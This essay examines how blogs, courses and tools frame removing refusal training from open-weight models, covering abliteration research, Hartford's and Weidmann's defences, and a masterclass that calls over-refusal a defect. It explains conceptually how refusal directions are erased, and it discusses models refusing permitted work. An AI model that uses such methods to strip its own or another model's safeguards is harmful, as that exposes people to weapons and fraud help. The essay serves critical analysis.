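# How practitioner courses and tutorials frame removing safety training from AI models

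## What is safety training, and what does it mean to remove it?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse certain requests or limit its answers to them. It is why a popular chatbot will usually refuse to answer a question about making explosives. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them so that the model stops refusing most of these requests. Since 2023, bloggers, course designers and toolmakers have described this as an ordinary engineering task.

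### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. At that stage it has no settled habit of refusing, and it continues a question about poisons as it would any other text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the intended result as a model that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones.

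Much of this teaching depends on human judgement. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes large numbers of workers who instruct models when and how to refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) explains two common techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, those judgements are used to train a second model to score answers, and the first model's weights are then adjusted to favour answers that score well. Direct preference optimization omits the scoring model and adjusts the weights directly from records of which answers people preferred. If the judges prefer a refusal when the request is for a forged prescription, the model becomes likely to refuse that request and similar ones.

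Safety training gives a model a learned tendency to refuse certain requests. There is no list of banned topics that a programmer could open and read, and the weights that produce refusals also produce grammar, arithmetic and chemistry. The model therefore answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. The second error is called over-refusal. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop because the wording resembles a request about violence. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats over-refusal as distinct from declining because a question is incomplete or because the model lacks the ability to do what the user wants.

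Safety training has mainly taught models to refuse, but *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains them to give explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the model's training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards safe answers for being helpful, so it can partly answer a borderline question that an older model would have refused. For models trained this way, counting refusals measures only part of what safety training does.

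### Why public weights change who is in control

Most people reach a chatbot through a company's website or programming interface, while the model stays on the company's machines. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, explains that this lets the developer update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it and for what. The company can also place filters around the model that check prompts and answers independently of its training. Users can try to get past these controls only through what they type. Phrasing a prompt so that the model answers something it would normally decline is called jailbreaking, and the company can respond to a jailbreak once it learns of one.

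An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, change and pass on, and the developer cannot recall it. Filters on the developer's servers do not come with the file, so whoever runs the model decides whether to install any. The developer also does not see the prompts. The remaining safeguards are in the weights: refusal training and, in some cases, gaps in knowledge that the developer creates by filtering dangerous material out of the training text. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) accordingly defines "uncensoring" as the deliberate removal of refusal behaviour from the weights, and excludes external filters from the definition.

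Removing safety training changes the model's weights, so the effect persists for every later user and in every copy. A jailbreak lasts for a conversation and takes some skill each time.

### Retraining and editing

There are two main ways to remove safety training. Retraining fine-tunes the model again on examples that reward it for answering requests it used to decline. Direct editing changes the model's weights, without further training, to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing. Practitioners call the editing method "abliteration", which CTC Sentinel explains as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". People also merge models that have already lost their refusals with other models, which carries the change into the combined model.

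Neither method is expensive. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that spent less than $200 to retrain most of the safety behaviour out of a model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a model of that size below $5. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples weakened a model's refusals, so a business that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may make it somewhat more compliant.

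People who remove a model's safety training usually call the result an "uncensored" model. "Modified model" is a more neutral name because it describes the change to the weights without implying that the original was censored.

### One direction, with qualifications

The editing method developed from a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. As a model processes a prompt, each step of the computation produces a list of numbers, often thousands long. A "direction" is a fixed pattern across such a list, and it can be present more or less strongly. In each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the researchers compared the lists produced when the model read harmful instructions with those produced when it read harmless ones.

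The researchers found a single direction in each model that they could erase or add to change whether the model refused. When they erased it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing, which suggests that the direction is necessary for refusal. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests as well, which suggests that it is also sufficient. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers then showed that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs, which made the finding useful to people who wanted to produce and share modified models.

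The effect was less uniform than the paper's title suggests. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, edited versions of Alibaba's Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent of requests. Edited versions of Meta's Llama 2 models complied with 4 to 23 percent when the requests came with Meta's default standing instructions, and 61 to 80 percent without them. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, warned that it might not carry over to larger or later models, and said it was unclear what the direction represented. It might represent "harm" or "danger" and be only indirectly connected to refusal.

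Later research has examined whether a model's recognition of harm is separate from its refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction in the model's internal activity for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusing it. Under some jailbreaks, the activity can still mark the request as harmful while the refusal disappears. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. The similarity between its harm and refusal directions was 0.16, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If this holds generally, a modified model may represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

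Other work suggests there may be more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every model it covers. Joad and colleagues derived separate directions from 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals, over-refusals, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmless and harmful. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. Erasing the safety direction was more selective. It suppressed safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

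In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on harmful requests and, separately, on harmless requests, such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion, that came with an instruction to refuse everything. One direction was enough to control the refusals that came from safety training, but even five directions together did not reliably control refusal in general.

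The part of the 2024 result that tutorial writers depend on has held up fairly well, at least in the small and medium-sized open models that these teams examined. The result was too simple as an explanation of refusal, and it doesn't establish what happens in the largest models. According to CTC Sentinel, abliterating those models has an uncertain outcome and often reduces their performance.

### The teaching materials

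Blog tutorials are the most visible kind. *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024) introduced many readers to the editing method within weeks of the research. It is a community article on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and has more than 900 upvotes. Labonne credits Arditi and colleagues and calls refusal a safety feature that is "crucial for preventing misuse", but objects in the same sentence that it makes the model less flexible. People still write such tutorials. *Uncensored Local LLMs 2026* (Ganglani, 2026), a ten-minute read, explains the method, discusses whether uncensored models are legal and gives guidance on running one.

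Courses include the removal of safety training in a sequence of lessons, which presents it as a skill practitioners are supposed to have. Courses overlap with blogs, since Labonne's article refers readers to a wider course on language models. Teachers can also use a modified model without teaching anyone to make one. In *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, Guézennec (2026), a French trainer, describes putting the same question to Anthropic's Claude and to Dolphin, a modified model, in front of a class. The difference between the answers shows the trainees what alignment is, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend.

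Product documentation is drier. Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes software agent includes refusal removal as a skill the agent can use, and lists the user requests that should trigger it. The documentation presents refusal removal as a feature, and the format leaves little room to discuss whether to use it.

Model cards, the documentation pages published with downloadable models, reach people who never read a tutorial. A person or organisation deploying a model may see no other account of how someone changed its weights. Two studies examine cards in general, without concentrating on modified models. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) analyses 265 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, and *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares a small sample of cards with published ethics guidelines.

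### What evidence exists

A close reading of a tutorial can show what it tells readers, which reasons it gives and which risks it leaves out, but not how typical it is or what readers do afterwards.

10a Labs counted 3,471 original modified models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, between January 2024 and March 2026. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* draws on 8,608 repositories, a broader count that includes repackaged copies. Both counts rely heavily on keywords in text written by uploaders, so they can miss modified models with unremarkable names. The search term "roleplay", which *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used, may also catch models built for fiction whose safety training nobody set out to remove. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) also collects modified models from Hugging Face, but it examines how criminals use them.

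*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models on a set of unsafe requests. On average, they complied with 80.0 percent of the requests, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. These compliance rates measure how often a model does what the user asks, so a model can score highly while giving wrong or useless answers.

The best evidence on the influence of tutorials comes from older research on software security. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) traces 1,161 insecure pieces of code from Stack Overflow into a collection of 1.3 million Android apps. *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (2017) reports over 100 vulnerable passages of application code that closely resembled tutorial code, including eight that were identical to it. So programmers do copy what they are shown, including its faults. The comparison with refusal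 removal is imperfect, because those programmers presumably did not want the security holes, whereas someone who follows an abliteration tutorial wants the refusals gone. It fits better for what readers pick up without choosing to, such as a tutorial's omission of a warning or its habit of skipping safety tests.

No systematic content analysis of refusal-removal tutorials appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Such a study would gather tutorials by a stated rule, code each one for its reasons, vocabulary and warnings, and count the results. The closest study, *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), analyses discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. It covers uncensored models in one short passage and examines forum discussions rather than tutorials. Foltýnek and Newton (2026) show that the method is practicable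 in *What Does YouTube Advise Students About Bypassing AI-Text Detection Tools?*, for which they coded the transcripts of 173 videos advising students on evading detection. Until someone does the same for refusal removal, nobody can say what share of the tutorials carry a warning, or whether the best-known ones are typical.

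## What reasons do tutorials and tool makers give for removing it?

Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, published an early defence of uncensored models in a 2023 blog post, *Uncensored Models*. He wrote it because people kept asking how he had produced four uncensored models he had released. Most of the post is technical, but he first asks whether alignment is a good thing that every model should have, and answers "yes and no".

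Hartford argues that models without refusals should exist alongside popular public chatbots that have them. He gives four reasons: models shouldn't all reflect one culture's values, alignment blocks valid uses, the owner of a computer should control it, and customised alignment needs an unaligned model to start from. He still thinks it "unarguably a good thing" that the public chatbots resist dangerous questions. He says spreading instructions for bombs or methamphetamine "is not a worthy goal", and he notes that alignment also gives companies legal and political protection.

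### Whose values?

The open chat models that Hartford discusses were trained largely on answers written by ChatGPT, so they picked up OpenAI's choices about what to refuse, "like a big brother teaching little brother". Hartford describes the result as aligned with American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive political bias. He points out that there are other countries, and factions within each one. He writes that "Democrats deserve their model. Republicans deserve their model," and that Christians, Muslims and every other interest group do too. He thinks there is no one correct alignment, and that even if there were, it wouldn't have to be OpenAI's.

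If all of that is true, it supports having many models with different refusals. A church that commissioned its own model would probably want it to decline some things that ChatGPT answers, so a model that declines nothing would suit the church worse than ChatGPT does. Groups also don't disagree about everything that safety training covers. Republicans and Democrats disagree about gun control, but neither party wants a chatbot to help somebody poison a reservoir. The argument is a good reason to reopen the contested refusals, but not to remove the rest.

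Hartford tried to remove "biased answers" from the training examples along with the refusals. A reader commenting under the post asks how he could know which answers were biased, and whether he was simply adding his own bias. Bias is a matter of judgement, in this case Hartford's, whereas refusals are fairly easy to spot.

Hartford could reply that he offers the model without refusals as a base for each group to build on, not as anyone's final model. This reason would then depend on his fourth one. He could also say that when groups disagree, the fairest rule is to let each user choose. That argument is somewhat persuasive for fiction and politics, but it is a liberal view about who should decide, and some of the groups he names might well reject it.

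His worry about who sets the values has academic support. *The other side of AI safety*, from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), presents the work of Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, researchers who argue that a method which reliably blocks dangerous content can block legitimate information just as well. A developer can delete material before training, or shape the answers during training through human feedback and guidelines. The *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), from the Munich machine-learning centre MCML, summarises their finding that a few AI providers and governments now hold this power.

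Removing refusals undoes only part of such control, though. If a developer deleted every account of a massacre from the training text, removing the model's refusals wouldn't restore that information. Slanted answers are a separate problem from refusals, and Hartford tried to filter them out. The editing method that Labonne teaches is newer and easier, but it targets refusals, so it does less for someone whose complaint is political bias.

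### Fiction, curiosity and flexibility

Hartford writes that "alignment interferes with valid use cases" and draws most of his examples from fiction. He says many aligned models refuse to help write about the torturers and murderers found in novels, or the unethical acts that fill popular stories like Game of Thrones. He defends erotic roleplay as legal and fair, whether or not one approves of it. He also defends curiosity, saying that wanting to know how to build a bomb is "completely different from actually building and using one".

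Labonne's much shorter argument, made in a 2024 tutorial, is that refusals limit a model's "flexibility and responsiveness". The tutorial gives no example of a legitimate request that a model refused, and it doesn't weigh this loss of flexibility against the misuse that refusals prevent. Labonne recommends the finished model for use "when you don't need censorship" but doesn't specify when that is.

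Labonne concludes with a broader justification, that abliteration "should be seen as a form of fine-tuning without retraining" and has other uses, such as creating MopeyMule, a model with a melancholic style. On this view, removing refusals is one adjustment among many, much like changing a model's tone. This describes the technique accurately, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to remove refusals, because removing them can harm people in ways that a gloomy tone doesn't.

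Hartford's examples are good, and few people would object to a novelist writing a murder. But removing all refusals goes much further than the complaint requires. A model with no refusals will write the murder scene, but it will also advise someone planning a real murder. A developer could serve the novelist by training a model to accept dark fiction, or to give partial answers, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do.

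Hartford's argument in the curiosity example addresses only the curious reader. He says that curiosity and the knowledge itself are not illegal, but a bomb-maker who types the same question gets the same answer. To justify answering both, he would need to argue that bomb-makers are very rare among the people who ask, or that they can easily find the information elsewhere.

The best reply is that only the developer can make the narrower fixes. A writer whose model declines a scene can't make the company retrain it, but can use a modified model now. Some people also need the dangerous answers. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in a story carried by WYSU that models without guardrails are useful for catching bad actors and for cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department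 of Homeland Security, said that police might use one to simulate terrorist attacks. More careful refusals wouldn't help these users, because they really are asking for harmful material.

They could perhaps get such models through a supervised arrangement instead of public download, but that is difficult to organise for open-weight models. According to the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned and WYSU quotes, it can be hard to tell legitimate from malicious uses once weights are public. The same difficulty counts against Hartford's argument, because someone who publishes a modified model for novelists cannot restrict it to novelists.

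The strength of the argument from valid uses also depends on how often current models still refuse reasonable requests. Researchers have measured this, but neither Hartford nor Labonne gives a figure. At least one professional course has since gone further than either of them by treating refusal as an engineering defect.

### Toasters, cars and knives

"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford writes. His toaster toasts when he wants, his car drives where he wants, and his lighter and knife burn and cut what he wants. He expects the same from an AI model on his own machine: "I do not want it arguing with me." He ends the post by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. His argument is that owning a tool gives the user control over it, and that this control makes the user, not whoever made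 or altered the tool, responsible for the results.

Owning something has never given people unlimited control over it where others may get hurt. Drivers choose where their cars go, but they need a licence and must obey speed limits, and their cars have brake lights to warn whoever is behind. Many lighters are designed to be hard for children to use. The toaster is a poor comparison because, unlike a car or a lighter, it is unlikely to injure a stranger.

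Unlike a knife, a model can also supply a plan or encourage its owner to carry it out. Hunter told the same reporter that it was "jarring" to see some abliterated models respond with lines like "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb", and he worried about the effect on a person with no other social connection. The known cases of misuse are still anecdotes. WYSU describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy "Trump Tower in the U.S.". On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted an AI model's help with scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration.

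The evidence about what the models can do is firmer. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites research that Anthropic published in September 2026 on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The model developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

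A defender of Hartford can fairly reply that the licence and the speed limit are rules about what drivers do, and that the law can punish someone who commits fraud with a model just as it punishes a dangerous driver. A model that refuses requests is more like a car that won't go to certain addresses. Most people would object to such a car, even knowing that burglars drive. Similarly, nobody proposes to stop word processors from typing ransom notes.

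For most requests this answer seems right, because the harm is small, or it falls on the user, or the police can deal with it afterwards. It works badly in the few cases where one person might kill a great many others, because punishment then comes too late. Ordinary property rules are strict in those cases too, and don't allow homeowners to fill their houses with explosives.

Hartford's ownership argument also doesn't cover publishing his models. Owning a computer may well entitle him to alter the copy of a model on it, but a published model can run on anyone's computer. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, drew a similar distinction when he told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that this differs from distributing finished models without restriction on a mass scale. People who download the models own their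 computers too, as Hartford could point out, but anyone a downloader harms had no part in the decision to share or use the model.

### Does customised alignment need a model without refusals?

Hartford's last reason is "composable alignment", by which he seems to mean that each group adds its own values to a common model. He says this requires starting with "an unaligned instruct model", because "without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of." An instruct model has already learned to follow instructions and answer questions.

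The rest of the post shows that "must" is too strong. Hartford explains that the same set of example conversations teaches a base model, which only predicts text, both to be helpful and to refuse. A group with its own values could therefore train a base model on examples that include its own refusals, and would not need a chat model without refusals. Hartford's own uncensored models also started from a base model.

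Calling what he made "unaligned" is also an overstatement. He removed only the refusals and the answers he judged biased. ChatGPT had written the remaining text, so a model trained on it presumably picked up much of ChatGPT's tone and many of its assumptions.

The remaining argument, convenience, is a reasonable one. Writing thousands of good example answers is a lot of work for a church or a small firm, and in 2023 people typically got such examples from ChatGPT, including its refusals. A chat model that follows instructions and refuses nothing would save them that work. Otherwise, the original developer's refusals might interfere with the group's own rules.

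Whether a model's refusals would obstruct a group depends on what the group wants. A school that wants a stricter model than the developer's can add restrictions to the ordinary version. A security team that writes test attacks needs the model to do something the developer's version refuses, so it needs some refusals removed, but only those that obstruct its work. It is unclear how many of the groups on Hartford's list also need refusals removed.

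Abliteration.ai now sells something close to what Hartford had in mind. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers businesses a model without refusals and a separate gateway for audits and rules written as code, under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." The gateway is meant to put some rules back, a step that Hartford's post leaves out. The advertised uses include security testing, trust and safety work and defence contracting, where customers plausibly need answers that an ordinary model would withhold. The website is a sales pitch, so it is not evidence that the gateway works.

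### Tools and power

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, has defended it to journalists partly by arguing that AI models are tools. In the story that WYSU carried, he said that AI is an information processing and retrieval system like a search engine, and that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". In November 2026 he told Stokel-Walker that Heretic "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more.

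A search engine finds existing pages, while a model can write a new plan for a particular user and revise the parts that fail. GLM-5.3 could also write some of the attack code. Comparing models to search engines doesn't justify a tool without limits, because search engines also leave out some results.

Weidmann can fairly say that Heretic adds no knowledge. Anything a modified model can explain was already in the weights its developer published, so the developer shares the responsibility. Heretic may change little for a skilled attacker, who could have got round the refusals anyway, but it removes a real obstacle for an unskilled one. Schwartz says that removing refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it.

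Weidmann's other argument is about power. He says a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in". He predicts that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". According to WYSU, he is working to keep Heretic available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

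The two arguments are in tension. If a model is only an answering machine, keeping the unrestricted version from the public would hardly permanently determine who holds power. If it is powerful enough for that, an unrestricted copy in the hands of a criminal gang is also a serious concern. The arguments don't strictly contradict each other, since the printing press was a tool and also changed who held power, but then calling a model a tool is no reassurance about misuse.

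Ball and Hackemann's work supports the claim that few organisations control what models may say. Other work that appears to support Weidmann supports a related claim instead. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls open-weight models "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism", which is an argument for publishing weights, not for removing refusals. A dissident who runs an ordinary open-weight model already has privacy and a copy that no government can withdraw. Removing the refusals would help only if they cover something the dissident needs to ask, which could happen if the developer answers to the government that the dissident opposes.

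Some powerful companies also support open models. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a ban or limits on open-weight models, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google signed within days of its release, leaving Anthropic as the only major company missing (Masnick, 2026). According to Stokel-Walker, Nvidia has also bought Hugging Face, the main site for sharing modified models. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two seemingly contradictory letters from the industry point toward the same future. If that is right, handing out weights does less to spread power than Weidmann hopes, because the same companies still own the chips and data centres.

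Anthropic's position is nearly the reverse of Weidmann's. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) quotes the company as denying that it ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, because people may misuse them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Iaso, a hostile critic, says this amounts to a ban. Anthropic and Weidmann both worry about irreversible harm, but Weidmann fears a permanent ruling class, while Anthropic fears an attack that a small group could carry out.

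Weidmann's case is strongest as a precaution, because people who wait until the concentration of power is obvious may have no means left to resist it. The word "forever" is harder to defend. The International AI Safety Report put the capabilities of open-weight models less than a year behind those of the best closed models, so the leading companies have not so far kept an advantage for long. It is also far from clear that spreading unrestricted models helps the weak against the strong, since the model that helps a citizen resist a state might also help a gang extort a hospital.

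### Arditi's doubts

Andrew Arditi, the first-named author of the 2024 research behind abliteration, has not sided with the tool makers or their critics. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker in November 2026. Stokel-Walker quotes him as an example of the AI community's wider uncertainty about whether Hugging Face should host models with their safety training removed.

The research can't settle the matter. Some take its result to mean that restrictions are futile, a view Hartford had already hinted at in 2023 with the heading "Even Google knows this is inevitable." But it doesn't follow that everyone should have easy access to finished models, for the reason Woodward gives. Others may take the same result as a reason not to publish the weights of dangerous models at all. Labonne addresses the question only in a closing sentence, which says that the technique shows "the fragility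 of safety fine-tuning and raises ethical considerations" but doesn't specify those considerations.

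## How does one professional course teach it?

Hartford and Labonne each briefly defend removing refusals before turning to the technical work. The *LLM Fine-Tuning Masterclass*, an online course for senior engineers, devotes a full 45-minute module to the reasons for removing them, and returns to those reasons in its closing module and a final project. In July 2026, the course had 24 modules and took about 30 hours. Three of the modules, totaling a little over three hours, cover what the course calls "Alignment Control (Uncensored)".

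The course's pages don't name an author, and it is unknown how many people have taken it or what they do for a living. One course can't show what courses in general teach. This one is worth reading closely because its case for removing safety training is more careful than Hartford's or Labonne's and includes conditions that theirs don't.

### Refusal as a defect

The course's argument depends on one sentence in the module *Why Uncensored*: "Over-refusal is an operational defect when the operator is authorized and accountable." The operator is whoever puts the model to work. Authorised operators have the legal and organisational right to do the task, like a penetration tester whom a company has contracted to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. Accountable operators answer for the result, because a licence, an audit log or a chain of command links them to it.

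A model receives only the text of a request, not the contract or licence that authorises it, so it can't distinguish a tester from a burglar who types the same words. Safety training therefore makes the model refuse sensitive requests by default. The course teaches that this default is right for a public chatbot, and it doesn't count refusing an unauthorised person as over-refusal. It objects to refusals only when the operator has permission and is responsible for the result. In that case, it calls the model "malfunctioning" and describes removing the refusals as a repair.

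This improves on Hartford's comparison with a toaster, because permission comes from a recognised role and not from owning the computer. But "defect" is a loaded word for what the module describes. A bank that asks every caller for a password isn't malfunctioning when it asks the account holder. A fairer complaint is that the account holder can give the password, while a tester can't prove anything to a model, so the model refuses however good the contract is. That is a real drawback, but whether removing the refusals is the right repair depends on what checks the operator's permission afterwards. For that check, the course relies on the harness, the software around a model that controls what its outputs may do.

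### Five uses

The module lists five uses that it considers legitimate, and asks of each what refusal costs the operator.

| Use | What refusal costs, in the course's account | What makes the operator authorised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security testing | A tester can't get attack code or a mock phishing email, and turns to worse tools | A signed contract with the client |
| Agents that use tools | The agent stops partway through a job | A login and permissions that the harness checks |
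| Medical and legal advice | A doctor gets evasive answers about a fatal prognosis; a lawyer can't get a clause drafted | A professional licence |
| Government and military analysis | The model declines, or adds ethical remarks that nobody requested | Security clearance and a chain of command |
| Fiction and roleplay | A villain's speech comes out bland | The work belongs to the writer |

The module offers outside evidence for only the first of these. It cites two benchmarks that security practitioners built to find models willing to do offensive work, and calls the problem "documented, not hypothetical". The benchmarks suggest that refusals frustrated some professionals enough for them to build a test, but the module reports no refusal rate from either. For the other four, it gives plausible but invented examples. The military one is the least convincing because it treats any ethical remark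 by the model as a waste of the analyst's attention and leaves out the possibility that the remark might sometimes be right.

The course ranks fiction as the least serious of the five uses and says that the other four justify the teaching. Including fiction still weakens the argument, because nearly everyone who downloads a model can then meet the module's two "non-negotiable" conditions, authorisation and accountability, without a contract, a licence or a log. Writers count as authorised because the story is their own, and as accountable because their name goes on it.

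The course's strongest example involves an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database or a command line, and acting on the results. In *Synthesis*, the last teaching module, a hypothetical company asks an agent to check one employee's access records for anything unusual. The model declines to write the database query because it seems to involve somebody else's data, and the job stops. In a chat, the user would rephrase the question, but when an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to do that.

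*Why Uncensored* describes such a model as refusing a call that "the harness already authorized", but in the course's own design, the harness checks a call after the model has written it. When the model refuses, the harness has approved only the operator's login. The course also exaggerates how bad a halt is. Its recommended harness also stops an agent whenever an action needs a human's approval, and the course doesn't call that an outage. A developer could send the model's refusals to a human in the same way.

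### The over-refusal audit

The module's *Lab Specification* then has students measure the problem themselves by sending an ordinary small model 20 requests from the five areas. They sort the answers into refused, "sanitized" and compliant, and write a paragraph for each area on the consequences of the failures. The specification calls a model "defective for the job" if it fails on 40 to 65 percent of the requests, which is the range it tells students to expect, though it gives no data to support that range.

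Measuring refusals before removing them is good practice, but the exercise's design raises the refusal rate. The specification says it uses a small model so that the rate will be high, and the models it suggests date from 2024. Hedged answers count as full refusals, although the specification calls them partial failures. Each request also has a justification, such as a licence or a client's consent, that is shown to students but not to the model. Only three of the 20 requests mention that the work is authorised. The exercise therefore mostly measures how a model responds to sensitive requests from strangers, and elsewhere the course defends refusal as the right default for strangers.

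Some of the requests would be hard to fulfill even for a willing model. Two involve working on intercepted material that they don't include, so the only sensible reply is to ask for it. Another is for a binding non-compete clause for an employer in California, where the law voids almost all such clauses. A good lawyer would say so before drafting anything, but a student following the marking scheme could record that warning as a failure. The scheme also has no category for declining a request because it is incomplete.

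As an optional extra, students repeat five of the refused requests with the authorisation stated. This tests the course's argument most directly, because it can distinguish a model that ignores evidence of permission from one that never received any. The specification predicts, again without data, that the model will often refuse anyway.

### Is refusal keyword matching?

The course explains the defect by claiming that refusal is "lexical pattern-matching against sensitive keywords". According to the module page for *Why Uncensored*, refusal therefore "fires on authorized work as often as on abuse".

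The first claim has some support. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports that a range of recent models still decline harmless requests containing terms that resemble unsafe ones. But a model can be oversensitive to certain words without checking requests against a list. Keyword matching also wouldn't explain Zhao and colleagues' finding that a jailbroken model can still register a request as harmful.

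Developers can also train models to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones more precisely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built FalseReject for this purpose. It contains 16,000 requests that look toxic but are harmless, paired with answers that reason explicitly about the context. *Why Uncensored* gives developers a choice between a model that doesn't refuse legitimate calls and an agent that sometimes fails, and it equates the first with removing refusals. Better training might achieve much the same result for the employee's access records, though not for the penetration tester.

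The course's exercise can't test the claim that models refuse authorised work "as often" as harmful requests, because it includes no harmful requests. The five ordinary models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* declined about 81 percent of unsafe requests on average. The course expects a rate of 40 to 65 percent for legitimate requests, even though it also counts hedged answers. This suggests that models refuse harmful requests more often, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two sets of requests are different.

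The course is right in one narrow sense, because the model has no basis for treating an authorised tester and a criminal differently if they send identical text. This problem has nothing to do with keywords, since a perfect judge of meaning would have it too.

### Moving refusal into the harness

The course's remedy is to remove the model's refusals so that it acts, and then to "harness the model so it executes only what it should". The harness does this with a policy gate between the model and its tools. When the model proposes an action, the gate checks it against written rules and lets it through only if they allow it.

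*Synthesis* gives several reasons for preferring a gate. People can read its rules and its log of decisions. The same action always gets the same decision, whereas a model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time. A hospital and a security lab can run the same model under different rules, and either can change a rule by editing a file, without retraining the model.

Using fixed rules to control a model's actions is sound engineering. A bank shouldn't rely on a language model's reluctance to stop payments from the wrong account. But rules cover only what their writer foresaw, and an attacker who finds a gap can exploit it every time until somebody edits the rules. A model's judgement is unreliable, but it can sometimes catch a harmful request even when each step looks permitted, such as copying out customer records, one allowed query at a time, for someone who has mentioned a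 plan to sell them.

The course calls a modified model in a weak harness "strictly MORE dangerous" than an ordinary model in a weak harness, because modification removes one of two imperfect safeguards, the model's refusals, and leaves only the gate. It therefore says that removing safety training increases the need for a harness. It tells students to review every attack they had expected the model to refuse, and it forbids deploying a modified model without a tested gate, though deployers may not follow this rule.

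The two modules also list bad practices, which they call anti-patterns: removing refusals for the thrill of it, treating "won't refuse" as though it meant "safe", putting off building the harness, and altering a model when all they need is to give some staff permissions that others lack. These warnings are sensible, and much more demanding than anything in Hartford's post or Labonne's tutorial.

The slides for the final project, *The Calibrated Uncensored Agent*, compare ordinary and modified models in weak and strong harnesses. They label an ordinary model in a strong harness "belt + suspenders", with the drawback that it may refuse legitimate work. That combination should be the safest, but the course aims for a modified model in a strong harness because it gets more done. Trading safety for usefulness is reasonable in some jobs, but the project presents moving refusal into the harness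 as the step that "makes the uncensored model safe".

The order of teaching also works against the course's own rule. This course teaches students to remove refusals, but a separate course teaches them to build a full harness, which by this course's reckoning makes up 98.4 percent of an agent. The home page lists the separate course, or equivalent experience, as a prerequisite, but *Synthesis* recommends it as the next step, and the final project supplies a simpler substitute for students who haven't taken it.

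### Downloads of unknown origin

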